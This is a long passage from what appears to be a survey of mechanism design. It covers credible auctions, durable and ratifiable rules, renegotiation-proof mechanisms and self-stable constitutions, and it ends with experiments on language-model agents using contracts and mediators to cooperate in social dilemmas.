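An ascending auction avoids this conflict by taking more than one round. The auctioneer raises the price until only one bidder is left, and that bidder pays the price at which the last rival quit. Suppose two bidders' values are uniform between 0 and 1, the minimum price is 0.5 and one bidder quits at 0.6. The auctioneer can sell for 0.6 now or invent a bid to push the price to 0.7. The remaining bidder's value is uniform between 0.6 and 1, so they stay in with probability 0.75. Inventing the bid therefore earns the auctioneer 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 on average, which is less than 0.6. In a second-price auction, the auctioneer already knows the highest bid and can invent one just below it without risking the sale.

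This depends on the auctioneer having set the best minimum price. Without one, if the rival quit at 0.3, pushing the price to 0.5 would earn 0.5 × (0.5/0.7), or about 0.36, so lying would raise revenue. The general proof uses the same idea. A safe deviation gives bidders no reason to change their strategy, so the auctioneer could openly adopt it as the rule. If it raised revenue, the original auction could not have been the most profitable.

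| Auction, with the best minimum price | One round of bids | Strategyproof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

Among the most profitable auctions, the ascending auction is the only one that is both strategyproof and credible. This result assumes that the auctioneer wants revenue, that bidders' values are independent and follow the same distribution, that higher values have higher virtual valuations, and that ties are broken in a fixed order. If the distributions differ, the result holds instead for a modified ascending auction, where the price may rise faster for one bidder than for another. A first-price auction is credible whatever the distributions, but it is close to the most profitable auction only under similar conditions.

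This is a serious problem for computed mechanisms. The linear program and the menu networks produce rules for a single round of reports, and whoever runs them sees every report before announcing a price. In a GemNet auction, a bidder's prices depend on the others' bids, so an operator could quote a higher price that different bids would have produced, and that bidder wouldn't notice. The revelation principle, which justifies this format, assumes that the designer can commit to the rules. As Akbarpour and Li point out, a designer who can't may need several rounds to limit what it knows at each stage.

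The mechanisms that extract the most from participants can also fail when the designer has a stake. In the Crémer-McLean example, if only the seller observes the signal, the seller can always announce that it was high and collect 2 from a buyer who reported 1. Crémer and McLean's auctions collect the bidders' full value under certain conditions. Akbarpour and Li proved that, under those same conditions, there may be no credible mechanism that does so, even over several rounds.

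Their definition covers only lies that no single participant could detect alone. If bidders announce their bids publicly and at the same time, the second-price auction is safe from invented bids. A designer might also supply a cryptographic proof that it followed the rules. But many auctions keep bids private for good reasons, such as protecting bidders' business secrets or making collusion harder.

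### When designers compete

When several parties propose rules at once, each designer's best mechanism depends on the others'. Suppose two sellers with no costs face ten buyers, who each want one item and value it at 10. If both sellers charge 10 and split the buyers, each earns 50. Either could earn 90 by cutting its price to 9 and attracting all ten buyers, so these prices will not last.

Now suppose each seller promises to match any lower price that most buyers report seeing at the other seller. If one cuts its price to 9, the buyers report this, the other matches it, and each sells five items for a total of 45. So neither seller gains from cutting its price, and both can keep charging 10. No single buyer can lower the price with a false report, because the sellers follow the majority. The buyers would all do better if they lied together, but truthful reporting is still an equilibrium.

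A seller that asked buyers only for their types could not make this promise, because it would learn only that each buyer values the item at 10, which it already knew. The standard revelation principle fails here because its proof assumes that a participant's best move in a mechanism depends only on their type, whereas a buyer's best move also depends on what the rival seller offers.

The obvious repair, having participants report the rival mechanism along with their type, leads to an infinite regress, because that mechanism may respond to reports about the first one, which responds to reports about the second, and so on. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) credits Larry Epstein and Michael Peters with the first solution, a class of universal mechanisms that can describe all such responses. Takuro Yamashita later showed that, with at least three participants,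 a simpler format supports a very wide range of outcomes. In this format, each participant recommends a mechanism to each designer, much as the buyers told the sellers which price to charge. With so many possible outcomes, the theory predicts little about which one competing designers will reach.

When several designers without private information deal with one participant, they need only offer menus for the participant to choose from. Galperti showed that this simplification and the inscrutability principle both fail when the designers have private information. In one example, the first designer has two equally likely types, and the participant must choose one of two options from the second designer. The first designer and the participant both do best if that choice matches the first designer's type. The participant can always choose correctly if the first designer's proposal reveals its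 type, but if both types make the same proposal, the participant has to guess and is wrong half the time.

Attar and colleagues also considered designers who may tell different participants different things about their rules. An auctioneer, for example, might reveal the minimum price to some bidders and keep it secret from others. In one example, a designer tells a single participant how its mechanism will work. This aligns their interests, so the participant no longer helps a rival punish the designer. In another, each participant receives a signal that means nothing alone but reveals a designer's decision when combined with another participant's signal. Designers can use such signals to coordinate in ways that no publicly announced mechanism allows, and the researchers warn that manufacturers could use them to collude through shared retailers.

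They also proved a new revelation principle for designers who can do this and who follow the rules they announce. With at least two participants, each designer need only send every participant a private signal and ask for an extended type, meaning the participant's own type and the signals it received from the other designers. Further rounds of communication add no new outcomes. Participants report signals instead of descriptions of mechanisms, which ends the infinite regress. But the signals can be any numbers between 0 and 1, so a linear program with a finite list of types cannot represent these mechanisms exactly.

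## When will participants agree to change the rules?

Participants can usually replace existing rules if everyone agrees. Whether everyone agrees depends on what they know at the time. They may decide before anyone has learned their type (the ex ante stage), after each has learned only their own (the interim stage), or after a mechanism has run and its outcome has revealed something about all of them (the ex post stage).

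*Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency. Each concept evaluates rules at one of three stages (ex ante, interim or ex post) and considers either only truthful mechanisms or every conceivable outcome. For a vote among participants who know their own types, the relevant concept is interim incentive efficiency. A Bayesian incentive compatible rule is interim incentive efficient if no other such rule makes some type of some participant better off without making any type of any participant worse off. At the ex ante stage, a participant may accept a loss for one of its possible types in return for a larger gain for another, but once it knows its type, it cares only about how the rule treats that type.

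### A good rule that loses a vote

Holmstrom and Myerson gave an example in which participants may unanimously reject an incentive-efficient rule. In a version of it, Kim and Lee run a business together and must choose one of three plans. Kim is either cautious or bold, and Lee's finances are either sound or fragile. The four combinations are equally likely, and each partner knows only their own type.

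| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious Kim | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bold Kim | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Sound Lee | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fragile Lee | 2 | 1 | −8 |

Their current rule chooses a plan from their reports:

| | Lee reports sound | Lee reports fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Kim reports cautious | A | B |
| Kim reports bold | C | B |

Under this rule, a cautious Kim expects 1.5, a bold Kim expects 6.5, and Lee of either type expects 1. Nobody gains by lying, although a sound Lee is indifferent, since telling the truth brings either 2 or 0 and lying brings 1 for certain. The partners' combined payoff averages 5. No Bayesian incentive compatible rule without payments can achieve a higher average, so this rule is incentive-efficient.

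Suppose an outsider proposes that they simply choose plan A. Lee prefers this with either type, because 2 is more than 1. A cautious Kim also prefers it, because 2 is more than 1.5. So half the time, both partners want to abandon the best available rule.

A bold Kim would vote no, which keeps the old rule in force but reveals to Lee that Kim is bold. A sound Lee then knows that an honest report will lead to plan C, worth 0, so Lee claims to be fragile and gets plan B. As a result, a bold Kim gets 4 from the old rule rather than 6.5. Counting both of Kim's types, the vote lowers the average combined payoff from 5 to 4.5.

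A yes vote also reveals information, and a careful voter takes this into account before voting. Lee's vote matters only if Kim votes yes, which Kim does only when cautious. In that case, a fragile Lee still gains from the change, but a sound Lee is indifferent because the old rule would also choose A. More generally, a participant should compare how the two sets of rules would work among the people who would vote for the change, who may be quite unlike the group as a whole.

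A secret ballot doesn't help much here. With only two voters, if Lee votes yes and the proposal fails, Lee knows that Kim voted no.

### Rules that survive a vote

Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule durable if it can withstand unanimous rejection of this kind. For any alternative a neutral outsider might propose, the voting game must have an equilibrium in which the participants are certain to keep the old rule and report truthfully under it. In this equilibrium, participants must also vote for the alternative whenever they would gain from it if everyone else voted for it. Without this requirement, any rule would count as durable, because a single yes vote changes nothing when everyone else votes no.

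They proved that durable rules that are also incentive-efficient always exist in their model. Under one such rule for Kim and Lee, the outcome is A whenever Kim is cautious. If Kim is bold, the outcome is B when Lee is fragile and is decided by a coin toss between A and C when Lee is sound. Kim's expected payoff is 2 if cautious and 4.25 if bold, and Lee's is 1.5. The combined payoff averages 4.625, so replacing the original rule with this durable one lowers it by 0.375.

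This rule stays in place because it is both strategyproof and efficient. Whatever the partners learn from a vote, they still have no reason to lie under the old rule, so anyone who votes no can expect to do at least as well as before. The vote and the rule that follows it form one larger mechanism, in which no type does worse than under the old rule. If some type did better, then by the revelation principle there would be a truthful rule that improves on the old one, contradicting the assumption that the old rule was efficient. So no type can gain from a vote. This argument doesn't hold for a Bayesian rule, because a vote can change the beliefs that give participants a reason to be truthful.

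A durable rule can still be a poor one. Legros (1989) discusses another of Holmstrom and Myerson's examples, in which two players each have type a or b with equal probability. Option A always gives each player 2. Option B gives each player 3 if their types match and 0 if they don't. The current rule always chooses A. The alternative asks the players for their types and chooses B if the reports match and A otherwise, which would give each player 2.5 on average.

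The current rule is nevertheless durable. Suppose each player expects the other to answer the new mechanism's question at random. B would then come up half the time regardless of their types, and the new mechanism would be worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75. Both players would vote to keep the current rule, which is worth 2. Holmstrom and Myerson defend this result on the grounds that nobody can force people to communicate effectively. Legros considered this argument correct but weak, because players who chose their rules before learning their types would hardly choose the worse one.

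Legros proposed a stricter test, strong durability, under which no equilibrium of any vote may leave any type better off than the current rule does. No rule that passes this test is worse for every type than another rule that passes. But Legros's proof that such rules exist requires extra conditions, including that at least one player's payoff does not depend on the others' types.

### Agreeing early and agreeing late

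Kim and Lee's difficulty comes from voting after they know their types. Before they learn them, Kim expects an average of 4 under the original rule without a vote on plan A and 3 with one. Lee expects 1 without the vote and 1.5 with it. If payments were possible, Kim could pay Lee between 0.5 and 1 to give up the vote in advance, and both would gain.

Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studied how much it matters whether parties bargain over a mechanism before or after they observe their private information. The Coase theorem holds roughly that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient deal. Arguments in the same spirit suggest that parties who can agree on a mechanism before they observe their information can reach an incentive-efficient outcome. If they start bargaining only afterward, their offers and refusals reveal some of that information, which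 may prevent them from reaching some outcomes.

Crawford also shows, more encouragingly, that at least one set of rules for choosing mechanisms lets parties who already know their types achieve the same incentive-efficient outcomes as parties who committed before learning them. Parties who start late can therefore still reach these outcomes, but they need a suitable procedure for choosing the mechanism.

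### When refusal leads to a game

Kim and Lee's participants could return to an old rule, but often the alternative to an agreement is a contest, such as a lawsuit or a price war, in which each side acts on its beliefs about the other. In *Ratifiable Mechanisms*, Cramton and Palfrey (1990) studied votes in which a refusal leads to such a contest. They assumed that an uninformed outsider proposes the mechanism, so the proposal reveals nothing, whereas one from a party with private information might. Everyone then votes at the same time, and a single veto starts the contest.

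Legal disputes are one of their examples. A customer might claim that a builder did faulty work. The builder's defence is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the builder knows which. A court would award the customer 20 against a strong defence and 60 against a weak one. Going to court would cost the builder another 20. It would cost the customer either 10 or 30, with equal probability, and only the customer knows which.

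A mediator proposes that the builder pay 35 to settle. If the customer learned nothing from the builder's refusal, they would expect an award of 40 and sue even if suing cost them 30. But if the customer takes a refusal as a sign of a strong defence, they expect an award of only 20 and drop the case if suing costs 30. Refusing then gives the builder an even chance of paying nothing.

| | Pays under the settlement | Expects to pay after refusing, if refusal teaches nothing | Expects to pay after refusing, if refusal suggests a strong defence |
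|---|---|---|---|
| Builder with a strong defence | 35 | 40 | 20 |
| Builder with a weak defence | 35 | 80 | 40 |

Everyone should accept by the usual test of individual rationality. Both types of builder pay less than they would after a refusal that revealed nothing about their defence, and the customer gets 35 instead of an expected 30 or 10. But if the customer naturally concludes that a builder who refuses has a strong defence, a builder with a strong defence does better by refusing. The conclusion is correct, because a builder with a weak defence would still rather accept and pay 35 than refuse and pay 40.

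Cramton and Palfrey call such a group a credible veto set. If the others believe that a refusal came from this group, everyone in it does at least as well by refusing, and everyone outside it does at least as well by accepting. A mechanism is ratifiable if each participant has either no credible veto set or one whose members are all indifferent between refusing and accepting, a condition the settlement does not meet.

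A different fixed payment would not solve the problem. A builder with a strong defence will pay at most 20, while a customer with low legal costs expects 30 from the court. A builder's acceptance can also reveal how strong its defence is. If only builders with weak defences accept, the customer with low costs could get 60 − 10 = 50 in court after legal costs, and would rather refuse a payment of 35.

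Cramton and Palfrey's worked example is a cartel of two firms whose production costs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each firm knows only its own cost. Under the proposed mechanism, the firm with the lower cost produces the monopoly quantity, the other produces nothing, and they share the revenue so that each has an incentive to report its cost truthfully. If either firm refuses the mechanism, they compete by choosing quantities. Provided that a refusal reveals nothing about the refusing firm's cost, each firm expects a higher profit from the cartel than from competition, whatever its cost. The gain is smallest for a firm with a cost of 0.22, which expects a profit of 0.0999 from the cartel and 0.093 from competition.

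However, a firm with low costs can gain by refusing. Its rival then expects it to produce a lot and cuts its own output, which makes competition more profitable for the firm that refused. The only credible veto set is all firms with costs up to 0.444, so the cartel agreement is not ratifiable.

This conclusion depends on how firms interpret an unexpected veto. Under a weaker standard, the intuitive criterion, the rival may suppose that the veto came from a firm with a cost of 0.562, and the cartel survives. Cramton and Palfrey object that the firms that would gain from vetoing have different costs.

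Agreement can also be easier when participants learn from a refusal. Suppose a proposed rule requires any firm that produces to make at least a small minimum quantity. A firm with high costs would prefer to veto the rule if it could do so without revealing anything. But it expects its rival to infer from a veto that its costs are high and compete harder, so it accepts. The proposal would fail the usual test even though everyone would support it.

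### When participants can rewrite the outcome

Participants can also abandon their agreement after the mechanism has run. For example, the threat to burn the divorcing couple's painting no longer deters lies if the spouses expect to agree later not to burn it.

In *Renegotiation-proof Mechanism Design*, Neeman and Pavlov (2010) asked which rules survive when the designer cannot stop participants from changing the outcome by mutual consent and does not know how they will bargain. They require that participants cannot jointly improve on the outcome, and that nobody can profit by lying to the mechanism and then renegotiating.

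Their first example has one seller, who values a good at 1, and one buyer, who values it at 0 or 2. Both know the buyer's value, but the mechanism's designer doesn't, so the buyer has to report it. If the report is 2, the buyer gets the good and pays a price. If it is 0, nothing happens. With any price strictly between 0 and 2, the buyer does best by reporting honestly and the outcome is efficient, as long as nobody can change the price afterwards.

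Almost all of these prices fail if the buyer and seller can renegotiate. At a price of 1.5, a buyer with value 2 gains 0.5 by being honest. The buyer can instead claim a value of 0, wait until the mechanism announces that there will be no trade, and then offer the seller 1.2. The seller gains 0.2 by accepting, and the buyer gains 0.8 instead of 0.5.

If the price is 0.5, the problem is reversed. A buyer who values the good at 0 claims to value it at 2, buys it for 0.5, and sells it back for 0.8 to the seller, who values it at 1.

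Only a price of exactly 1 survives renegotiation, because the buyer then already receives the whole gain from trade and can't gain more by lying and bargaining again. The VCG mechanism uses the same idea, with payments that make each participant's gain rise and fall with the group's. Neeman and Pavlov proved that when two participants know each other's types, and each one's values depend only on its own type, the rules that survive renegotiation are exactly the efficient ones whose payments are of this kind and sum to zero.

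That last requirement can be impossible to meet. Suppose the seller's value also varies and is either 1 or 3. Trade is then worthwhile only if the buyer's value is 2 and the seller's is 1. Let P be the payment from buyer to seller in that case, and P₀ the payment when the buyer's value is 0 and the seller's is 1.

- The buyer must pay exactly the seller's value for the good, so P = P₀ + 1.
- The seller must receive exactly the buyer's value for it, so P must be 2 more than the payment when both values are high.
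- No report that leaves the good with the seller may change the payment, so all three cases without trade have the same payment, P₀.

The buyer's side therefore requires P = P₀ + 1, and the seller's side requires P = P₀ + 2. No rule can satisfy both conditions, so none survives renegotiation.

If the buyer and seller each know only their own value, and all possible values are equally likely, the conditions need to hold only on average, and some rules survive. But under all of these rules, a buyer with value 0 and a seller with value 3 together expect to lose 0.25, so at least one of them would refuse to join.

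If there are at least three participants and they all know everyone's types, every efficient outcome can survive renegotiation. In Neeman and Pavlov's mechanism, two participants report, and both pay a large fine to a third if their reports differ. The third will not agree to give the money back. With only two participants, a fine on both would have to leave the group, so they would agree to cancel it. With three or more, every efficient outcome can also survive under certain conditions when types are private but correlated, although the mechanism then relies on payments tailored to the prior, much like Crémer and McLean's bets.

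These results rule out many computed mechanisms if participants can freely revise the outcome. When each participant's values depend only on its own type, a rule can survive only if its outcome is always efficient. Computed mechanisms often waste something, for example by keeping an item unsold or leaving a bridge unbuilt, because the waste discourages lying.

Private information can sometimes keep the parties from overturning a wasteful outcome, though. In another of Neeman and Pavlov's examples, a good is equally likely to be worth 0 to the buyer and 1 to the seller, or 2 to the buyer and 1.5 to the seller. Only the seller knows which. A rule that forbids trade wastes 0.5 half the time, but the parties will not overturn it. The seller would sell the better good only for at least 1.5, and would also sell the worse one at that price, so the buyer would pay at least 1.5 for a good worth only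 1 to the buyer on average.

### Less demanding tests

Neeman and Pavlov's test is severe because a rule must withstand every plausible way of renegotiating. Evans and Reiche (2013), in *Mechanism Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation*, considered just one. A planner sets rules for a buyer with private information and a seller with none. After the buyer sends a message, the seller may propose a new mechanism, and the buyer may accept it or insist on the original outcome.

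If the buyer's message revealed their type (how much they want the good), the seller would use this to take all the remaining gain. So the buyer chooses at random among messages that understate their type. The seller learns only that the buyer's type is at least as high as the message, and the seller's best response is to offer the original mechanism again. The buyer then makes the choice they would have made if nobody could change the rules.

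This works only if, for every type, the quantity traded is at least what the seller would have chosen without the planner and no more than the efficient quantity. The quantity also must not rise too steeply with the buyer's type. Many standard mechanisms meet these conditions, including some that fail Neeman and Pavlov's test. Whether the rules survive therefore depends heavily on who may propose a change and when.

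*Mechanism design without commitment* (Vartiainen, 2013), a preliminary draft, relaxes the test differently. A planner may redesign the mechanism as often as they like, but a redesign counts as a threat only if it would itself survive further redesign. Vartiainen proves that with finitely many types and some conditions on preferences, the planner always has a consistent plan for what to do after every possible history.

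The draft applies this to trade between one buyer and one seller, where the best feasible mechanism sometimes prevents a worthwhile trade. The planner can keep the parties from renegotiating that outcome by controlling what they learn. After a failure to trade, they know only that both values are high, both are low, or the buyer's is high and the seller's is low. A trade is worthwhile in the last case, but any new mechanism for identifying that case would have to prevent trade in the other two. The parties could not commit to that, so they accept the original outcome.

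### Voting rules that would survive themselves

Larger groups seldom require unanimity for every change. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) define a constitution as a voting rule for ordinary business and a possibly different rule for amendments. They call a constitution self-stable if the group would not vote to change it under the constitution's own rules.

Suppose three partners must decide how many votes are enough to approve a project. Two of them think one vote should be enough, and the third thinks it should take two. Nobody wants to require all three. If they use the same threshold for projects and for amendments, every threshold defeats itself:

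- If one vote is enough, the third partner can raise the threshold to two alone.
- If two votes are needed, the other two partners lower it to one.
- If all three votes are needed, they all agree to lower it to two.

The partners can end this cycle by requiring two votes to amend the rules but only one to approve a project. The third partner then can't change the rules, because neither of the others would vote to do so.

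The published version, *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), proves that every group in this model has at least one self-stable constitution. It also shows that for many groups, none of these constitutions uses the same rule for amendments as for ordinary business.

Finding a voting rule that would choose itself in every group is much harder. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) describes a result by the economist Semih Koray about voters who rank voting rules by the outcomes they produce. When there are at least three alternatives, dictatorship is the only rule that always chooses itself, treats the alternatives alike and respects unanimous preferences.

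### What rules made during an interaction need

These results suggest that agents who want to adopt a computed mechanism partway through an interaction need a fallback that applies if they fail to agree. The fallback works best if its value does not depend on what anyone believes. In a simple sale, the fallback may be that no trade takes place. Refusing may still reveal information, but that information does not change what the person refusing will get. If the fallback is a contest, participants have to judge a proposal by what the others would learn from a refusal, as the builder and the customer did.

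Participants also need to agree on how they will adopt new rules before anyone has a particular change in mind. Unanimity protects each participant from changes that would hurt it, but it allows one participant to block an improvement. A lower threshold makes change easier but gives participants who might lose from a change less reason to join. In either case, the procedure should specify who may make proposals and what voters will learn from the count. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), for instance, language-model agents may propose only a limited number of amendments at each periodic review.

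A deadline helps because it makes one of the proposals final. Evans and Reiche assume that the seller can commit to a second mechanism, and suggest that perishable goods or a lack of time may make this possible. Without a deadline, a seller who fails to sell at a minimum price can try again at a lower one. Vartiainen cites work by Preston McAfee and Daniel Vincent showing that as the loss from waiting disappears, the seller's minimum price stops being effective.

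Even with a deadline, participants may want to undo the outcome together. To prevent this, they could sign a contract under which they owe a large sum to an outsider if they renegotiate. Cramton and Palfrey point out that the outsider gets nothing if the participants never renegotiate, and so has reason to cancel the contract for a small fee. The penalty works only if the outsider refuses such offers. When nobody can commit to refusing them, participants are safer with rules that are both efficient and strategyproof, even if other rules would do better in theory.

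### Does choosing a mechanism require another mechanism?

A sceptic may object that if participants need a mechanism to settle their differences, they also need one to choose that mechanism, another to choose the procedure for choosing it, and so on without end.

The regress stops in practice because some fallback applies without anyone's agreement. Kim and Lee's old rule stays in force if they agree on nothing new, and a customer can sue without the builder's consent. With a fallback in place, participants can start with a very simple procedure in which someone makes a proposal and it takes effect if nobody vetoes it. They can make progress even if a better procedure exists. Crawford's result also shows that a good procedure at the second level can be enough for the parties to achieve everything they could have by committing early.

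Stable rules are also possible when there is an endless series of possible redesigns. Vartiainen's planner faces such a series and can still form a plan that remains consistent at every step. Koray's result is a reason not to look for one democratic voting rule that justifies itself everywhere, but Barbera and Jackson's self-stable constitutions only have to suit a particular group.

The objection is correct that participants cannot choose everything by agreement. They inherit a fallback and an initial procedure from the law, an earlier contract or the operator of the platform they use, and both affect the result. For example, if binding arbitration had to follow a failed settlement, the builder could not hope to make the customer drop the case by refusing to settle. Whoever sets the fallback and initial procedure therefore has some of a designer's power, even if every later change needs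 unanimous consent.

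## What happens when AI agents choose their own rules?

The theory of how participants adopt new rules assumes that they can work out every consequence of a proposal. Researchers have recently begun to test what language-model agents do when they can propose rules for their own interactions. Most of these experiments use social dilemmas in which the players know each other's payoffs, so nobody has a type to lie about. In a social dilemma, each player gains by acting selfishly, but all of them would be better off if none did.

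### Contracts and mediators

In this research, a contract is an agreement that attaches payments to actions or outcomes. A mediator is a third party that players may choose to let move for them, following a plan they know in advance.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how each of them works. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Under our example contract, a player who defects pays 2 to the other player.

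| Own move | Other player's move | Payoff without the contract | Payoff with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| defect | cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| cooperate | defect | 0 | 2 |
| defect | defect | 1 | 1 |

Without the contract, defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does. So both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. With the contract, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation the better choice, because a player gains only 1 by defecting. If both cooperate, neither has to pay.

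Both players should sign, since refusing leaves them with 1 each. Joint agreement matters because promises of payment do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each player makes them alone, a result Tewolde and colleagues cite from Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie.

A mediator can achieve the same outcome without money if it cooperates for both players when both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, a player earns 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If the other player acts independently, both choices earn the same amount, so delegating is never worse than defecting. A mediator that also cooperated for a lone delegator would fail, because the other player could defect and earn 3.

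### Six models and four dilemmas

CoopEval compared contracts and mediators with two older ways of sustaining cooperation, repetition and reputation. Under repetition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the moves from the last three rounds. Under reputation, players change partners every round and see how their current partner treated others. In one version, they see only the partner's own recent games, while in the other they also see the records of the partner's former partners, those players' former partners, and so on.

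Tewolde and colleagues proved that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each of the four arrangements has an equilibrium that produces that outcome. For repetition and reputation, this requires that further rounds be likely enough and that players see enough of the past. But it is also still an equilibrium for everyone to defect, so theory alone is not enough to predict how agents will behave.

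The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash. They counted Gemini as two models, because they ran it both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The instructions told every agent to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral names such as A0 and A1. Each combination of models played three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions in four dilemmas:

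- The prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs above.
- In the public goods game, each of three players can put 1 unit into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally, so a player gets back only 0.5 of each unit contributed.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, both earn that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. Each wants to undercut the other until both charge 2.
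- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate, but the second player can get 20 by keeping everything.

Agents chose a contract in these steps:

1. Each agent proposed a contract by filling in a whole number for every action. A positive number is what a player taking that action receives from the others, and a negative number is what it pays them. The contract in our example would be 0 for cooperating and −2 for defecting.
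2. All the agents saw the proposals and marked the ones they approved of. The proposal with the most approvals won, and the program broke ties at random.
3. Each agent decided whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if everyone signed.
4. The agents played the game, and the program added the payments to their scores.

An agent proposed a mediator by filling in a template with one action for each possible number of delegating players. After the vote, each player could delegate or act independently. The experiment's software enforced the completed template. Because the template was fixed, agents could not, for example, add a round of play or make a payment depend on a combination of moves.

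### How well the agents cooperated

The researchers rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. For example, an average payoff of 1.843 in the prisoner's dilemma becomes 0.843. Rescaling each game's published payoffs this way gives the following results.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
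|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, partner only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Tewolde's account of the project, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, gives the same averages as the paper. The account includes five games, but the averages cover only the four dilemmas. The fifth, the stag hunt, served as a separate check.

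Almost all of the lead that contracts have over mediation comes from the public goods game. In the other three games, contracts average 0.78 and mediation averages 0.77. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when the mediator was good, and with three players, at least one is more likely to act alone. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but still chose at random to stay unpredictable.

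These weaker models account for much of the difference between arrangements. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which each model kept playing the same way, but models that earned more became more common. After 1,000 steps, the averages were 0.999 with contracts, 1.000 with mediation and 0.992 with repetition, but only 0.021 with no arrangement.

Contracts can also move money between agents, so one participant can get a bad deal even when average scores are high. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 with contracts, less than the 1 it would get if nobody contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player earns when everyone contributes. The margins of error are wide, but Tewolde and colleagues also observed that Claude could be "overly nice" under contracts.

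### Do agents do best with rules they can easily understand?

Tewolde suggests that the ranking reflects "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what an arrangement changes and use that to make a good decision. A contract states the new payments, and with a mediator an agent only has to decide whether to delegate. But a reputation system requires agents to interpret histories and predict what others will do.

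Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Agents did worse when they also saw the records of their partners' partners, although this information should help them distinguish a cheat from a player punishing one. In the prisoner's dilemma, showing agents two past rounds instead of three raised the average payoff from 1.36 to 1.54 with the longer records and from 1.41 to 1.49 with the shorter ones. A language model that classified the agents' reasoning found uncertainty about other players in 58% of decisions under reputation, far more than under any other arrangement.

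The stag hunt nearly reverses the ranking of arrangements from the dilemmas. In this game, two hunters do best if both hunt a stag, but a hunter who tries it alone gets the least. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the players mainly need reassurance. Average payoffs were 3.67 with no arrangement, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition, and 4.89 and 4.96 with the two reputation systems. Contracts were also the only arrangement that did not solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. If legibility matters, it must depend on the game as well as on the arrangement.

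A different explanation is that agents rely less on predicting others under contracts. Under a good contract, cooperating is best whatever the others do. In the traveller's dilemma and the trust game, no mediator of the kind tested can make delegating best in every case, so an agent has to expect the others to delegate too. Under reputation, an agent must also guess how future partners will judge its behaviour. This explanation is separate from legibility, because a contract could be very hard to read and still make cooperation the best choice in every case. To tell the two explanations apart, an experiment would have to keep the incentives fixed and vary only how hard the rules are to understand.

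Tewolde points out that the selection procedure may also explain part of the success. One good proposal is enough if the others recognise it, so a weak model can benefit from a contract it could not have designed. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. In the trust game, the success rate was 83% for Claude and between 50% and 67% for the other models. Sharing the returns in that game can lower a player's payoff by 10, so the contract has to shift at least that much, compared with just over 1 in the prisoner's dilemma.

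### Bargaining over the terms

Earlier research used reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. Andreas Haupt and colleagues let such programs bargain over one number in a contract whose form was fixed. Julian Yocum and colleagues extended this to the computer game Minecraft. Other researchers trained programs to use mediators.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) gave language models more room to negotiate. Two agents cross a board of red and blue squares and pay a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One agent starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips for the neutral start and goal squares. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left. During the game, agents can promise to pay for each other's moves,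 and can break those promises. Without contracts, the six models broke 32% of their promises on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

Before the game, the agents could talk freely and agree on a contract. The researchers tested three forms of contract, and a separate language model acted as judge.

| Form of contract | What the agents negotiate | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
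| Coded squares | Who pays for which squares | The judge writes a list, both agents confirm it, and the game transfers the chips automatically |
| Prose squares | Who pays for which squares | The judge rereads the negotiation at every move and decides whether the contract covers it |
| Coded points | How many of the 20 points for finishing to hand over | The judge writes down the amounts, both agents confirm them, and the game transfers the points at the end |

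The agents chose the terms, but the researchers had decided what a contract could cover. Under the coded contract for squares, the total score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each agent needed the other's chips, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a coded one and only 46% with a prose one.

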